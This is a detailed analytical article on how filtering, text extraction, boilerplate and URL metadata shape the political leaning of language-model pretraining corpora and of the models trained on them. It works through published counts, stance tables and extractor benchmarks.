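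Differences between the corpora are less certain than the leftward lean they share. The counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile are identical to those in the paper's previous version, so the team probably carried them over, even though it has since replaced the classifier. Dolma 3 appears only in the latest version, so its lower ratio could reflect the new classifier as much as the corpus. The older Dolma, used for OLMo 2, had a ratio of 2.75, higher than those of RefinedWeb and the Pile. If that count also came from the old classifier, the most consistent comparison available is between these three corpora, and Dolma leans furthest left of them, even though Dolma 3 leans left the least in the table above.

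### Counting by outlet

Ceron and colleagues also made a check that does not depend on reading the text. They matched documents' web addresses to the 94 American news outlets in Braghieri and colleagues' data and counted the pages from left- and right-leaning outlets. The results look much more lopsided:

| Corpus | Left share of slanted documents | Left-leaning outlets' share of matched pages |
|---|---|---|
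| Dolma 3 | 64% | 84.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 69% | 85.9% |

Much of the gap comes from the list of outlets, which has 74 on the left and 20 on the right. If each outlet supplied the same number of pages, 79% of the matched pages would come from the left. The paper's earlier version adjusted for this. It found 2,624 pages from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones in the older Dolma, a split of 84% to 16%, but reported a weighted left share of 59.3%. Comparing the average number of pages per outlet, about 35 on the left and 24 on the right, gives exactly this figure. The same adjustment would lower the table's outlet figures to about 60% for Dolma 3 and 62% for RefinedWeb, slightly below the document figures.

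The two counts also treat pages differently. The list has no neutral outlets, so a local television station with mild coverage has to be listed as left or right. Slant also varies a lot within outlets; a match report in the Guardian, for example, is not left-leaning text. The appendix describing the check is unclear about which documents the team counted, so it is hard to say how many such pages are in the totals.

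The 94 outlets also supply only a small part of the slanted text. In the older Dolma, about 3,110 of some 300,000 sampled documents came from a listed outlet, while the classifier found 17,434 slanted documents in the same corpus. Even if all of those 3,110 documents were slanted, at least 82% of the slanted documents came from elsewhere. A domain rule that covers only the biggest American news sites would therefore miss most of the slanted text in a corpus like this. If every page from these outlets leaned the way its outlet does, dropping all 94 would lower the left-to-right ratio only from 2.75 to 2.44.

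A longer list of sites would make the count more complete. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides standardized web addresses from three training corpora, including C4 and RefinedWeb, and statistics on the domains in 96 Common Crawl archives. Anyone with political ratings for a few thousand sites could use these data to count many more than the 94 sites, but would still miss small blogs, which rating organisations rarely cover.

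### News outlets on the left, blogs on the right

In the earlier version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning text came more from blogs and left-leaning text more from established news outlets. The main sources of left-leaning documents in the older Dolma and Dolmino were the Guardian and HuffPost, followed by the New York Times and the Washington Post. Dolma's right-leaning documents came more from FreeRepublic, a conservative forum, and Townhall, a conservative opinion site, than from National Review, the Telegraph and the Spectator. In Dolmino, which went through stricter quality filtering, the right-leaning text was almost entirely blog posts. Two Christian fundamentalist sites, the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, were more prominent there than Townhall.

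If that pattern holds more widely, a rule that favours established outlets would move a corpus to the left, even if its designers cared only about accuracy or good editing. This is an inference, since nobody has applied such a rule and recounted. For example, suppose a rule kept half of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 but a quarter of the right-leaning ones, because fewer of these came from newspapers. The ratio of left- to right-leaning documents would double from 1.77 to 3.54.

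The counts from the older Dolma give a rough idea of the effect of reweighting. If a developer repeated every page from the 94 outlets five times, and all of those pages leaned the same way as their outlet, the ratio of left- to right-leaning pages would rise from 2.75 to about 3.5. The real increase would be smaller, because many of the pages are neutral. Of the 94 outlets, 74 lean left and 20 lean right, so a developer who favours the most visited American news sites will mostly favour left-leaning ones. This imbalance also makes the outlet count a poor measure of the corpus as a whole.

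The OLMo data allow a rough test of this inference, since Dolmino is more strictly filtered than Dolma. The ratio of left- to right-leaning material was higher in the older Dolmino (3.12) than in the older Dolma (2.75), as one would expect if stricter filters favoured newspapers and reference works over blogs. In the OLMo 3 versions, however, it was lower in Dolmino (1.66) than in Dolma (1.77). The two corpora differ in more than the strictness of their filtering, so neither comparison is strong evidence, but stricter curation evidently does not always push a corpus to the left.

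Document-level filters could have the same effect as a list of established outlets. A quality classifier that gives polished prose high scores would probably score a newspaper report above a forum post, even without using their sources. It could also shift the political balance by scoring some topics higher than others. In Dolma 3, 16 of the 20 most common topics in left-leaning documents were also among the 20 most common in right-leaning ones. Gender roles and racism were among the topics only on the left-leaning list, and Christianity and business were among those only on the right-leaning list. A filter that gave sermons low scores would therefore remove more right-leaning text than left-leaning text.

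### How far corpora differ

Ceron and colleagues suggest that differences in curation "may have only limited impact" on the political make-up of a corpus. If so, the choice between domain-level and document-level filtering may not matter much.

Their evidence comes from measuring where each corpus stands on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, read the slanted documents and judged whether each one supported or opposed a given policy. On 200 documents labelled by people, about 78% of the positions it reported were correct, and it found 84% of those that were there. The team then calculated a stance for each issue:

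$$\text{stance}=\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

where $S$ is the number of documents in support and $O$ the number opposed. A stance of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. The table shows the stances that follow from the team's published counts for the older Dolma and Dolmino, RefinedWeb and the Pile.

| Policy | Dolma | Dolmino | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
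|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (e.g. minority rights) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
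| Restrictive financial policy (e.g. budget cuts) | −0.56 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

All four corpora lean left on all eight issues. For the four pretraining corpora in the latest version, the correlations between stances range from 0.93 to 0.997.

This supports the claim about direction, but a filter could still change the strength of a corpus's lean quite a bit. A correlation measures whether two corpora rank the issues in the same way and with similar spacing, and ignores how strong the stances are. If one corpus had stances half as strong as another's on every issue, the correlation would still be 1. In the table, opposition to law-and-order policies is more than twice as strong in Dolmino as in the other three, and opposition to restricting migration is more than three times as strong as in the Pile. The team also compared the Pile and RefinedWeb with Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on each issue,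 and 15 of the 32 differences in strength were statistically significant.

The corpora are also poorly suited to comparing site-level with document-level filtering, because their developers did not select news sites by reputation or political leaning. The similarity between the corpora mainly shows that different ways of gathering and cleaning general text, most of it from the web, lead to similar political leanings. A corpus restricted to, say, 500 approved publishers might look quite different. It is also not very surprising that stances lean left in every corpus, because the team measured them only in documents already classified as left or right, and more of those documents were on the left in each corpus.

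### A count of C4 by topic

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined text on 15 politically sensitive topics in C4, the 2019 corpus from which FineWeb took some of its rules. The paper found clear left leanings on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced.

*Political Bias Detection in Language Models* (2026) describes code that uses lists of keywords and search queries, rather than random sampling, to collect text on topics in three groups: economics and markets, governance and civil rights, and social and cultural values. This method yields plenty of text on each topic but cannot show how common that text is in C4. Suppose abortion articles lean left by three to one and tax articles are evenly split. The overall balance then depends on how many there are of each, which only a sample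 of the whole corpus can show. Keywords can also bias the selection toward one side, because opponents in a political dispute often use different words for the same thing.

You et al. prompted ChatGPT and Claude to label the texts from the perspectives of several invented people, to avoid relying on a single point of view. But two chatbot families produced all of these perspectives, and both lean left on standard tests, so the labels may be wrong in similar ways. Ceron et al. used a single perspective and compared the results with labels from human readers, which makes the error rates of their labels easier to estimate.

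The C4 study by You and colleagues is more careful in one respect. It added equivalence tests, which check whether the difference between left and right is smaller than a threshold chosen in advance as negligible. An ordinary significance test can show that the two differ, but failing to find a difference does not show that they are balanced, since the sample may be too small. The study also corrected for the number of tests, because some of the 15 topics would otherwise look biased by chance.

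The two studies' findings agree on social issues but not on economic ones. In RefinedWeb, documents that oppose free-market policies outnumber those in favour by nearly three to one (1,153 to 397), while C4 looked roughly balanced on economic topics. The corpora themselves could differ, since C4 is older and the sources within even a single corpus, FineWeb, have changed since 2020. The methods could also explain the gap, because a keyword search for economic topics will find many articles about markets that take no side, whereas the RefinedWeb figures exclude such documents.

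### From the corpus to the model

To test whether models pick up the political leaning of their training data, Ceron and colleagues compared each corpus's stances with those of the model trained on it. They gave the models 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a week". Each statement appeared in six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and with 12 different instructions. The models answered each combination 30 times. The resulting 2,160 answers per statement give a much steadier measurement than a single questionnaire.

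Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the stances of data and models was 0.88. For OLMo, the correlation was already high before post-training. The earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.88 between the OLMo 2 base model and Dolma, and 0.92 or 0.93 between each of the three post-trained versions and their post-training data. The paper interprets this as a sign that models acquire their political stances mainly during pretraining, when web filters would have their effect.

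Pythia is the exception, as its correlation with the Pile is not statistically significant. The earlier version put it at 0.63. With only eight issues, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. By the standard formula, even a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.46 and 0.98. The Pythia result therefore does not rule out an influence from its training data, and the other results leave the strength of the connection uncertain.

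Even a precise correlation would not show that the data caused the models' stances, because the corpora are so similar that a model's stances would match almost any of them. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so a model whose stances correlated with RefinedWeb at 0.82, as Falcon 2's did in the earlier version, would have to correlate at between 0.77 and 0.86 with the Pile, which it never trained on. This similarity also means that the gap between Falcon's 0.82 and Pythia's 0.63 comes mostly from the models and not from their data. Pythia may answer less consistently, a problem the team also found with the OLMo 2 base model.

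Some of the stances in post-training data may come from older models, because developers often have existing chatbots write the example answers. Like the correlation between corpora, the correlation here also ignores how strong the lean is. It cannot show whether a corpus with a ratio of 2.5 produces a more left-leaning model than one with a ratio of 1.8, which a developer choosing between filters would need to know.

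A study by You and colleagues tested how models' answers changed after further training on politically slanted text. They conclude that political bias in web text can carry over into a model's output. Changing the data deliberately gives better evidence of cause than comparing existing corpora. But they used fine-tuning, in which a finished model learns from a small, concentrated dataset. Text that shifts a model in fine-tuning may have a much weaker effect in pretraining, where it is mixed with trillions of other tokens.

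## Menus, sidebars and comments that stay in the training text

A training document made from a news page often contains more than the article. It may also include parts of the menu, headlines of other stories, an appeal for donations or readers' comments, which can have their own slant. Counts of slanted documents don't capture this, because they assign each document a single slant. The extractor that turns the page into plain text affects how much of this extra text reaches a model more than the filter does.

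### How extractors find the article

HTML has a tag for marking articles, but Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dripper* that sites use it inconsistently. Many sites put the main text in generic containers with advertisements in between, so extractors have to rely on other clues.

jusText, an extractor from 2011 that developers still use, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its link density (how much of the text is inside links) and its share of very common words such as "the" and "of". A menu is short and consists of links, so jusText drops it. Boilerpipe, which is about as old, uses similar features but learns its decision rules from examples. Trafilatura relies more on the page tree and falls back on jusText when its own rules fail. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, explain that jusText focuses on full sentences, while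 trafilatura also tries to capture lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse applies simple rules about tags and text patterns and is built for speed.

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces how developers chose between these programs, mostly for practical reasons. The Pile's developers picked jusText after looking at samples of its output. The team behind DCLM, another open corpus, picked resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than trafilatura and led to equally good benchmark scores. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses jusText because it yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens. C4's developers used none of these programs. They took Common Crawl's ready-made text and kept only lines that end in a full stop or similar punctuation, which removes menus but also the article's headline.

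### One page, four versions

Suppose the page with the regional newspaper's rent-control article has a menu ("Home / News / Politics / Opinion"), a neutral 400-word report and links to three other stories, one of them headed "Rent caps are theft by another name". Below these are an appeal ("Billionaires own most of the news you read. Help us stay independent.") and 300 words of reader comments, most of them angry about the vote. The table shows what four methods would probably do with this invented page, judging by their published rules.

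| Part of the page | C4's punctuation rule | jusText | Trafilatura | Small model that labels blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | drops | drops | drops | drops |
| Report | keeps, without its headline | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Links to other stories | drops | drops | usually drops | drops |
| Donation appeal | keeps | may keep | may keep | drops |
| Comments | keeps most lines | keeps the longer ones | keeps if set to include comments | keeps |

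The report is neutral in every version, but the text kept with it differs. C4's rule keeps a left-leaning appeal and a set of right-leaning comments. It would also keep a linked headline that ended in a question mark, because that counts as final punctuation. The model that labels blocks removes the appeal but keeps the comments, which still make up about 43% of the text.

### The same pages through three extractors

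Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of extractor affects a whole corpus. They extracted the same crawled pages with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, then ran each version through DCLM's filters and deduplication. The main filter was a quality classifier that kept the top-scoring 11% of pages. Of the pages that remained in at least one version, only 39% remained in more than one.

A page can pass in one version and fail in another because the classifier scores the extracted text, and a leftover menu or a missing paragraph changes the score. The versions can also differ by chance, because the team deduplicated each one separately and a different copy of the same story could survive each time. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, since a second round of deduplication on the combined pages removed 7–8% of the tokens.

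The models trained on the three versions performed about equally well. With one billion parameters, they scored 28.5 (resiliparse), 29.6 (trafilatura) and 29.3 (jusText) on a standard set of language tests. When the team trained the resiliparse and trafilatura models three times each, they averaged 28.3 and 28.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. Models with similar averages can still differ greatly on particular kinds of content. On questions about tables, a model whose table pages came from resiliparse beat the other two by 8 and 10 percentage points, mainly because jusText tends to delete tables and trafilatura sometimes loses their contents. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't show that the models are politically similar.

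The figures for individual websites are more relevant to politics. If the three extractors had contributed equally, each would have supplied a third of a site's pages. But on 26.7% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor supplied 60% or more of those pages, and on 7.6% one supplied 80% or more. Changing the extractor therefore changes how much weight some sites get, as a domain-level filter would. If an extractor handles the layout of a large conservative site poorly, the corpus loses conservative text for technical reasons. The study doesn't report which sites gained or lost pages.

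Extractors also differ on pages that are mostly links. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) includes a test on 2,000 pages designed to trap crawlers, each with only a title, metadata and links. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of them. Two other extractors kept the link text, but a later quality filter removed these pages. Headlines in an article's sidebar are more likely to stay in the training text than the same headlines on a front page, because the article's prose can get the whole page through the filter.

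### Small models that label each block

A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory replaced most of the hand-written rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents the method and a corpus built with it, and Liu and colleagues describe a later version. A program first removes scripts, page headers and any sidebar that the site has tagged as one, then divides the rest of the page into blocks. The model reads a shortened copy of the blocks and labels each "main" or "other". It cannot invent text because it can output only these labels. The program then copies the "main" blocks from the original page.

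Running even a small model on every page of Common Crawl would cost too much. Ma and colleagues therefore group pages from the same part of a site that share a template, run the model on one page per group, and turn its labels into rules for the others. By their estimate, Common Crawl's 300 billion pages fall into about 1.2 billion groups, so the model processes only 0.4% of the pages. But if it mislabels a donation appeal as part of the article, the appeal is likely to stay on every page in the group, which has 250 pages on average.

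The method also depends on what the team considers content. The team's rules for human annotators count article text and user comments as main content, but exclude advertisements, footers, lists of related articles, usernames and timestamps. An extractor that followed these rules perfectly would keep the comments but remove the names that show where one speaker stops and the next begins.

The team gave each extractor an F1 score based on how many five-word sequences its output shared with the text the annotators chose.

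| Extractor | The team's own benchmark | Older benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.783 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| jusText | 0.478 | 0.693 |

The first version of the method, used for AICC, scored 0.818 on a slightly different edition of the team's benchmark. Dripper's lead over trafilatura is much smaller on the older benchmark, which combines other researchers' test sets. Part of its lead on the team's benchmark may come from the team's definition of content, which the older extractors were not designed to follow.

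The improvement was especially large on forums and question-and-answer pages, where the score rose from 0.577 with trafilatura to 0.854 with Dripper. Blogs and forums were an important source of right-leaning text in the older Dolma. If better extraction helps forum threads pass the later filters, it could add right-leaning text to a corpus, but nobody seems to have checked.

Ma and colleagues tested whether better extraction produces better models. They processed two Common Crawl archives with their method and with trafilatura, applied identical filters, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on AICC, the text extracted with their method, averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for the model trained on the trafilatura text. Most of the gain was in general knowledge. *Dripper* reports the same scores, so the two papers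 describe a single experiment.

The gain of 1.1 points is not much larger than the noise in these scores. The AICC model was ahead at 14 of 15 checkpoints, but near the end of training its average fell by 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next and then rose by 1.0. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing clutter, because AICC's documents were on average 16% longer than trafilatura's, so the method also kept text that trafilatura lost.

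In another comparison, AICC did worse than FineWeb. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens from each of several corpora in *UltraX*. Models trained on AICC averaged 41.6% on ten benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for FineWeb. The researchers may have used a version of AICC without the filters from the original experiment, which would explain the reversal.

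None of these studies measured political leaning. Their benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, reading, tables and code. A first test would take fairly little compute, since researchers would only have to run a slant classifier on several extractions of the same news pages, without training a language model.

### How leftover text could carry slant

Even a good extractor leaves some unwanted text in a corpus. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents, which had already gone through trafilatura and FineWeb's filters. The model labelled 14% of the lines as low quality. Promotional text and spam made up 2.2% of all lines and navigation 1.0%. Most of the other low-quality lines were formatting errors, references and contact details. The 14% probably doesn't include reader comments, because the researchers counted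 forum posts and similar writing as good text.

Only a small part of this material is likely to be political, but some of it appears on thousands of pages. A newspaper might print the same appeal under every article for years. If the appeal says that billionaires control the press, the corpus contains that claim once for every page it isn't removed from, while the newspaper's best column on media ownership may appear only once.

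Models can memorize text that many pages share. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) provides some evidence of this from Wikipedia.

Its researchers checked whether models could reproduce text from pages too new to be in their training data. The models reproduced some passages, and most of those the researchers traced were boilerplate from much older pages. For example, a page created in January 2026 about submissions for an Academy Award used wording that similar pages had carried since 2012. These passages were factual templates, though, and a model that can recite a donation appeal doesn't necessarily adopt its politics. Repetition probably also has diminishing returns. Training corrects a model's prediction errors, so once the model can predict the appeal word for word, further copies change it very little.

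A document-level filter can remove the column "Rent caps are theft by another name" because it is strongly slanted, but keep hundreds of neutral reports that have its headline in the sidebar. The sidebar may also be more slanted than the newspaper as a whole if it favours popular opinion pieces.

Comments can lean the opposite way from the article above them or the whole site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that reader comments often survive text extraction, while programmatic advertisements, which automated systems place on pages, do not. No study seems to have compared the slant of comments and the articles they accompany in a training corpus, so even the direction of the comments' effect is unknown.

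Leftover menus, sidebars and comments could also cause errors in a filter that selects pages by slant. Ceron and colleagues set up their classifier to look for partisan terms, as Braghieri's raters had done. A neutral report on inheritance law could therefore get a "right" label because several commenters wrote "death tax", and a filter that removed slanted pages would then delete the report along with the comments. The risk may be modest, since the classifier still found most of the slanted documents in a sample from Dolma, where such leftover text is common.

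### Removing repeated passages and single lines

Ordinary deduplication does little about repeated appeals, because it compares whole documents. Suppose two different 400-word articles end with the same 40-word appeal. Each document then has 436 overlapping runs of five words, and 36 of these lie entirely within the appeal. The similarity between the documents is

$$s=\frac{36}{436+436-36}\approx 0.043.$$

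With FineWeb's settings, the chance that MinHash treats the two as duplicates is less than one in a billion. FineWeb's rule against duplicated lines doesn't help either, because it only counts repetition within a page.

A developer can instead search for repeated passages. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes exact copies of documents, then near-copies, and then cuts repeated boilerplate from the documents that remain. The last step could catch a long appeal even if no one knew its wording. It would leave most comments in place, because each normally appears on only one page.

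Rules for single lines work best on standard phrases. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) lists typical leftovers such as "Newsletter", "Membership" and "Thank you for reading". The rules in *FLUX* (2026) delete breadcrumb trails, cookie notices and lines that begin with prompts such as "Follow us", while keeping the rest of the page. The most political leftovers are the hardest to catch with such rules because they look like ordinary writing. On the invented rent-control page, the rules would remove the menu but probably miss the linked headlines, the appeal and the comments.

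Researchers who study news coverage have dealt with this by working through one outlet at a time. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), they collected 3,314 articles from 131 American and other national outlets

 and noted the phrases that each outlet repeated before, within or after its articles. They then cut this text out. Such lists can catch a political appeal in full sentences, but compiling them by hand for millions of sites is impossible.

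Language models can do similar work at scale. Henriksson and colleagues trained a classifier on GPT-4o mini's labels and used it to delete low-quality lines from 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. Small models trained on the cleaned text took about a third fewer training steps to match the best score of those trained on the original text on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to output editing commands, such as deleting lines 12 to 15 or replacing a string. It edited 61.6% of FineWeb's documents and deleted lines from about half of them, but removed only 8.5% of the tokens. Of the line deletions, 45% were near the end of a document, where appeals and lists of related stories often appear. On AICC it removed 33.2% of the tokens, although some of this may have been formatting. Training on the edited FineWeb raised the average score on ten benchmarks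 from 45.1% to 46.1%. Neither team tested the political leaning of its models.

Another option is to have a model rewrite the page. *RePro* (2025) instructs the model to leave out menus, advertisements and generic footers but to keep anything related to the topic, "even tangentially". Under that rule, the model would probably keep comments about the vote and might keep a related headline.

All these methods, and the finer filtering of single tokens, work inside the page. Domain-level and document-level filters give the whole document one weight, so neither can remove a sidebar from a page it keeps. A domain-level filter can remove a newspaper's appeals and comments only by dropping the newspaper. A document-level filter can drop pages with more comment text than article text, but it leaves the menus, sidebars and comments on the pages it keeps. Even if it perfectly selected neutral articles,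 but each 400-word article still ended with the same 40-word appeal, about 9% of the words in the corpus would lean in one direction.

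## What models learn from the identity of a website

House style, regular bylines, favourite subjects and an appeal printed under every article can all identify a text as a particular newspaper's. These features help a model predict the next token, since a page that opens like a conservative opinion site will probably continue like one. The model can learn a separate pattern for each source, and a prompt that resembles one source can lead it to reproduce that source's style and views.

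For a model that had learned its training text perfectly, the probability of continuing a prompt $x$ with the text $y$ would be

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_h p(h\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,h).$$

Here $p(h\mid x)$ is the probability that a text beginning with $x$ comes from site $h$, and $p(y\mid x,h)$ is how often that site continues such a text with $y$. If nothing in the prompt indicates its source, the model's probability for each answer is an average over all sites, weighted by how much each has written on the subject. If the prompt clearly resembles text from one site, the probabilities are close to that site's own.

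A filter can affect these two kinds of answer differently. Suppose a corpus has 100 articles on rent control. Site A published 60 of them, including 48 in favour, and site B published the other 40, including 8 in favour. The table shows how often an ideal model would argue in favour, assuming that when B is in the corpus, a prompt in B's style has a 90% chance of coming from B.

| What the filter does | No hint of the source | Prompt in B's style |
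|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 56% | 26% |
| Drops site B | 80% | 80% |
| Drops 20 of B's 32 opposing articles | 70% | 44% |

After a domain filter removes website B from the training data, prompting the model to imitate B no longer changes its answer, because the model has not learned a pattern for B. A document filter leaves a milder version of B in the data. A political questionnaire that names no source measures only the model's default answers, so it can miss much of what a filter has changed.

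### Traces of the training mixture

Some evidence suggests that a model's text reflects the make-up of its training data when the prompt gives no hint of a source. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to tell which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, where guessing would score 33.3%, even though all three come from Common Crawl and went through similar filters. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

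Three models, each trained on a single corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu), then generated text starting from one token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.15% of the generated passages to the right corpus. Its accuracy on passages from the corpora themselves was only slightly higher, at 89.76%. In another test, a model trained on books, GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl produced the four kinds of text in roughly the proportions of its training data.

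That last result matches the formula's prediction for a prompt without a source, and suggests that halving a site's share of the corpus would roughly halve its influence on the model's default answers. But these are traces of whole corpora, which are easier to tell apart than two newspapers, and they may have nothing to do with politics. One is the blank lines that DCLM's extractor often inserts between sentences.

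### Training with the web address in front

Researchers can put a label before each training document to identify its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from a pool of 100 million "junk" biographies, most of which the model never saw. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two, although they didn't tell the model what the token meant.

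Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a name like wikipedia.org and expect real web addresses to work the same way. They didn't test any real addresses, which are much less informative than a single label that perfectly separates useful text from junk. If they are right, a model may learn more from some sites than those sites' share of the corpus suggests. Counts of left- and right-leaning documents would then be a less reliable guide to what the model learns.

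In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's real host name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The models were not trained to predict the name. For the last 10%, the team left the names out so that the models would also work without them. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks, with five worked examples and no web address in each prompt.

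| Parameters | Training tokens | Trained without addresses | Trained with addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |

An ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses cut the data needed by a third. The gains are small, and the team trained each model only once. Repeating the last tenth of training with different data changed the average by about 0.1 points, but that probably understates the variation between full runs. The 1.6-billion-parameter model also improved when the team trained it on C4 (by 1.1 points) and RefinedWeb (by 0.8), which is more reassuring.

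The benefit apparently comes from knowing which documents belong together, not from the names themselves. When Gao and colleagues replaced each host name with a random string, the score was again 56.7. A model could therefore learn that a group of pages shares a political outlook without any information about the publisher's reputation. Grouping by content, using short topic labels written by another language model, worked about as well, with a score of 56.6.

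The final phase without addresses was essential. A model that had an address before every document until the end of training scored 50.3 on prompts without one, over five points below a model that had never seen addresses. So training with source labels can change how a model answers when no source is named, even if the documents stay the same.

Other experiments found smaller or less consistent benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and put the full web address before 90% of the documents. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the model trained without them, and it matched that model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without examples, the scores were nearly the same (46.9 and 46.7). Labels for quality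 or topic didn't speed up training, and adding a quality score to the address removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao's recipe, which ends with a phase of training without addresses, and found no gain. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software could explain why their result differed from Gao's.

Long and short prompts may give different results because a model trained with addresses relies on identifying the source, and a long prompt provides more clues to it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages with known rules. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, labels helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal which rules had produced it, and could do harm when it was shorter. Most political questionnaires use short prompts, so benchmark gains with five examples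 are weak evidence of how address labels would affect a model's answers to a single policy statement.

Researchers also disagree about whether labels other than web addresses help training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores speed up training more than coarse ones. Fan and colleagues may have seen no benefit from quality scores because theirs were too coarse.

### Naming a site in the prompt

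If a model is trained on text with web addresses attached, a user can put an address in the prompt to make the model imitate a particular source. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Salesforce's 1.63-billion-parameter model, which was trained partly on text with full web addresses. The researchers invented a CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister. With 2007 in the address, the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. With 2018, it wrote about Donald Trump and Theresa May, and began with "JUST WATCHED", a label from CNN's site. Given an invented address for a George Clooney interview, it wrote about his acting career when the address was in CNN's style section and about Trump when it was in the politics section. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a model trained with full addresses could learn separate patterns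 for a newspaper's reporting and its opinion pages.

The same model can also estimate which source a sentence came from. For "Global warming is a lie.", the forum r/unpopularopinion ranked first and r/conspiracy second. Without the full stop, r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, ranked first. Because one punctuation mark can change the ranking, these estimates are weak evidence of where a model got a political claim.

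Gao and colleagues measured more systematically how naming a site affects a model. On a test of common-sense questions, their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster in the prompt, 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7 with no address. Putting Wikipedia's address first also made the generated text less toxic, as judged by an automatic classifier. It had a smaller effect on the toxicity of the ordinary model, which had trained without address labels. Apparently a model can learn some source-specific patterns from unlabelled text, which may contain site names and links. On the ten benchmarks, however, well-chosen addresses raised the ordinary model's average by 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the model trained with addresses.

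Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, separated the effect of labels in training from the effect of labels in the prompt. They trained models on English-language news from four continents, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer for each of two countries. The table shows how often it moved towards the right answer for both countries when the prompt named the country and continent.

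| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Naming the place in the prompt accounted for most of the switching, and labels in training added only 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. In a separate test of how well the models predicted news text, the web address alone helped almost as much as all three labels together. A web address identifies the outlet and often reveals the country.

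Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models without any articles from one continent. These models were worse at predicting text from that continent, with or without labels. This supports the middle row of the rent-control table, where naming a source cannot make a model reproduce a pattern that was missing from its training text.

None of these experiments measured political leaning. The closest is a test in *MAPLE* that uses survey questions about opinions in different countries, on which the 3-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points, but knowing which opinions are common in which country is different from leaning left or right. Törnberg and Schimmel found a shift when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. This is only indirect evidence, because the claim describes the reader and not the source of a text, and the effect could come from later training.

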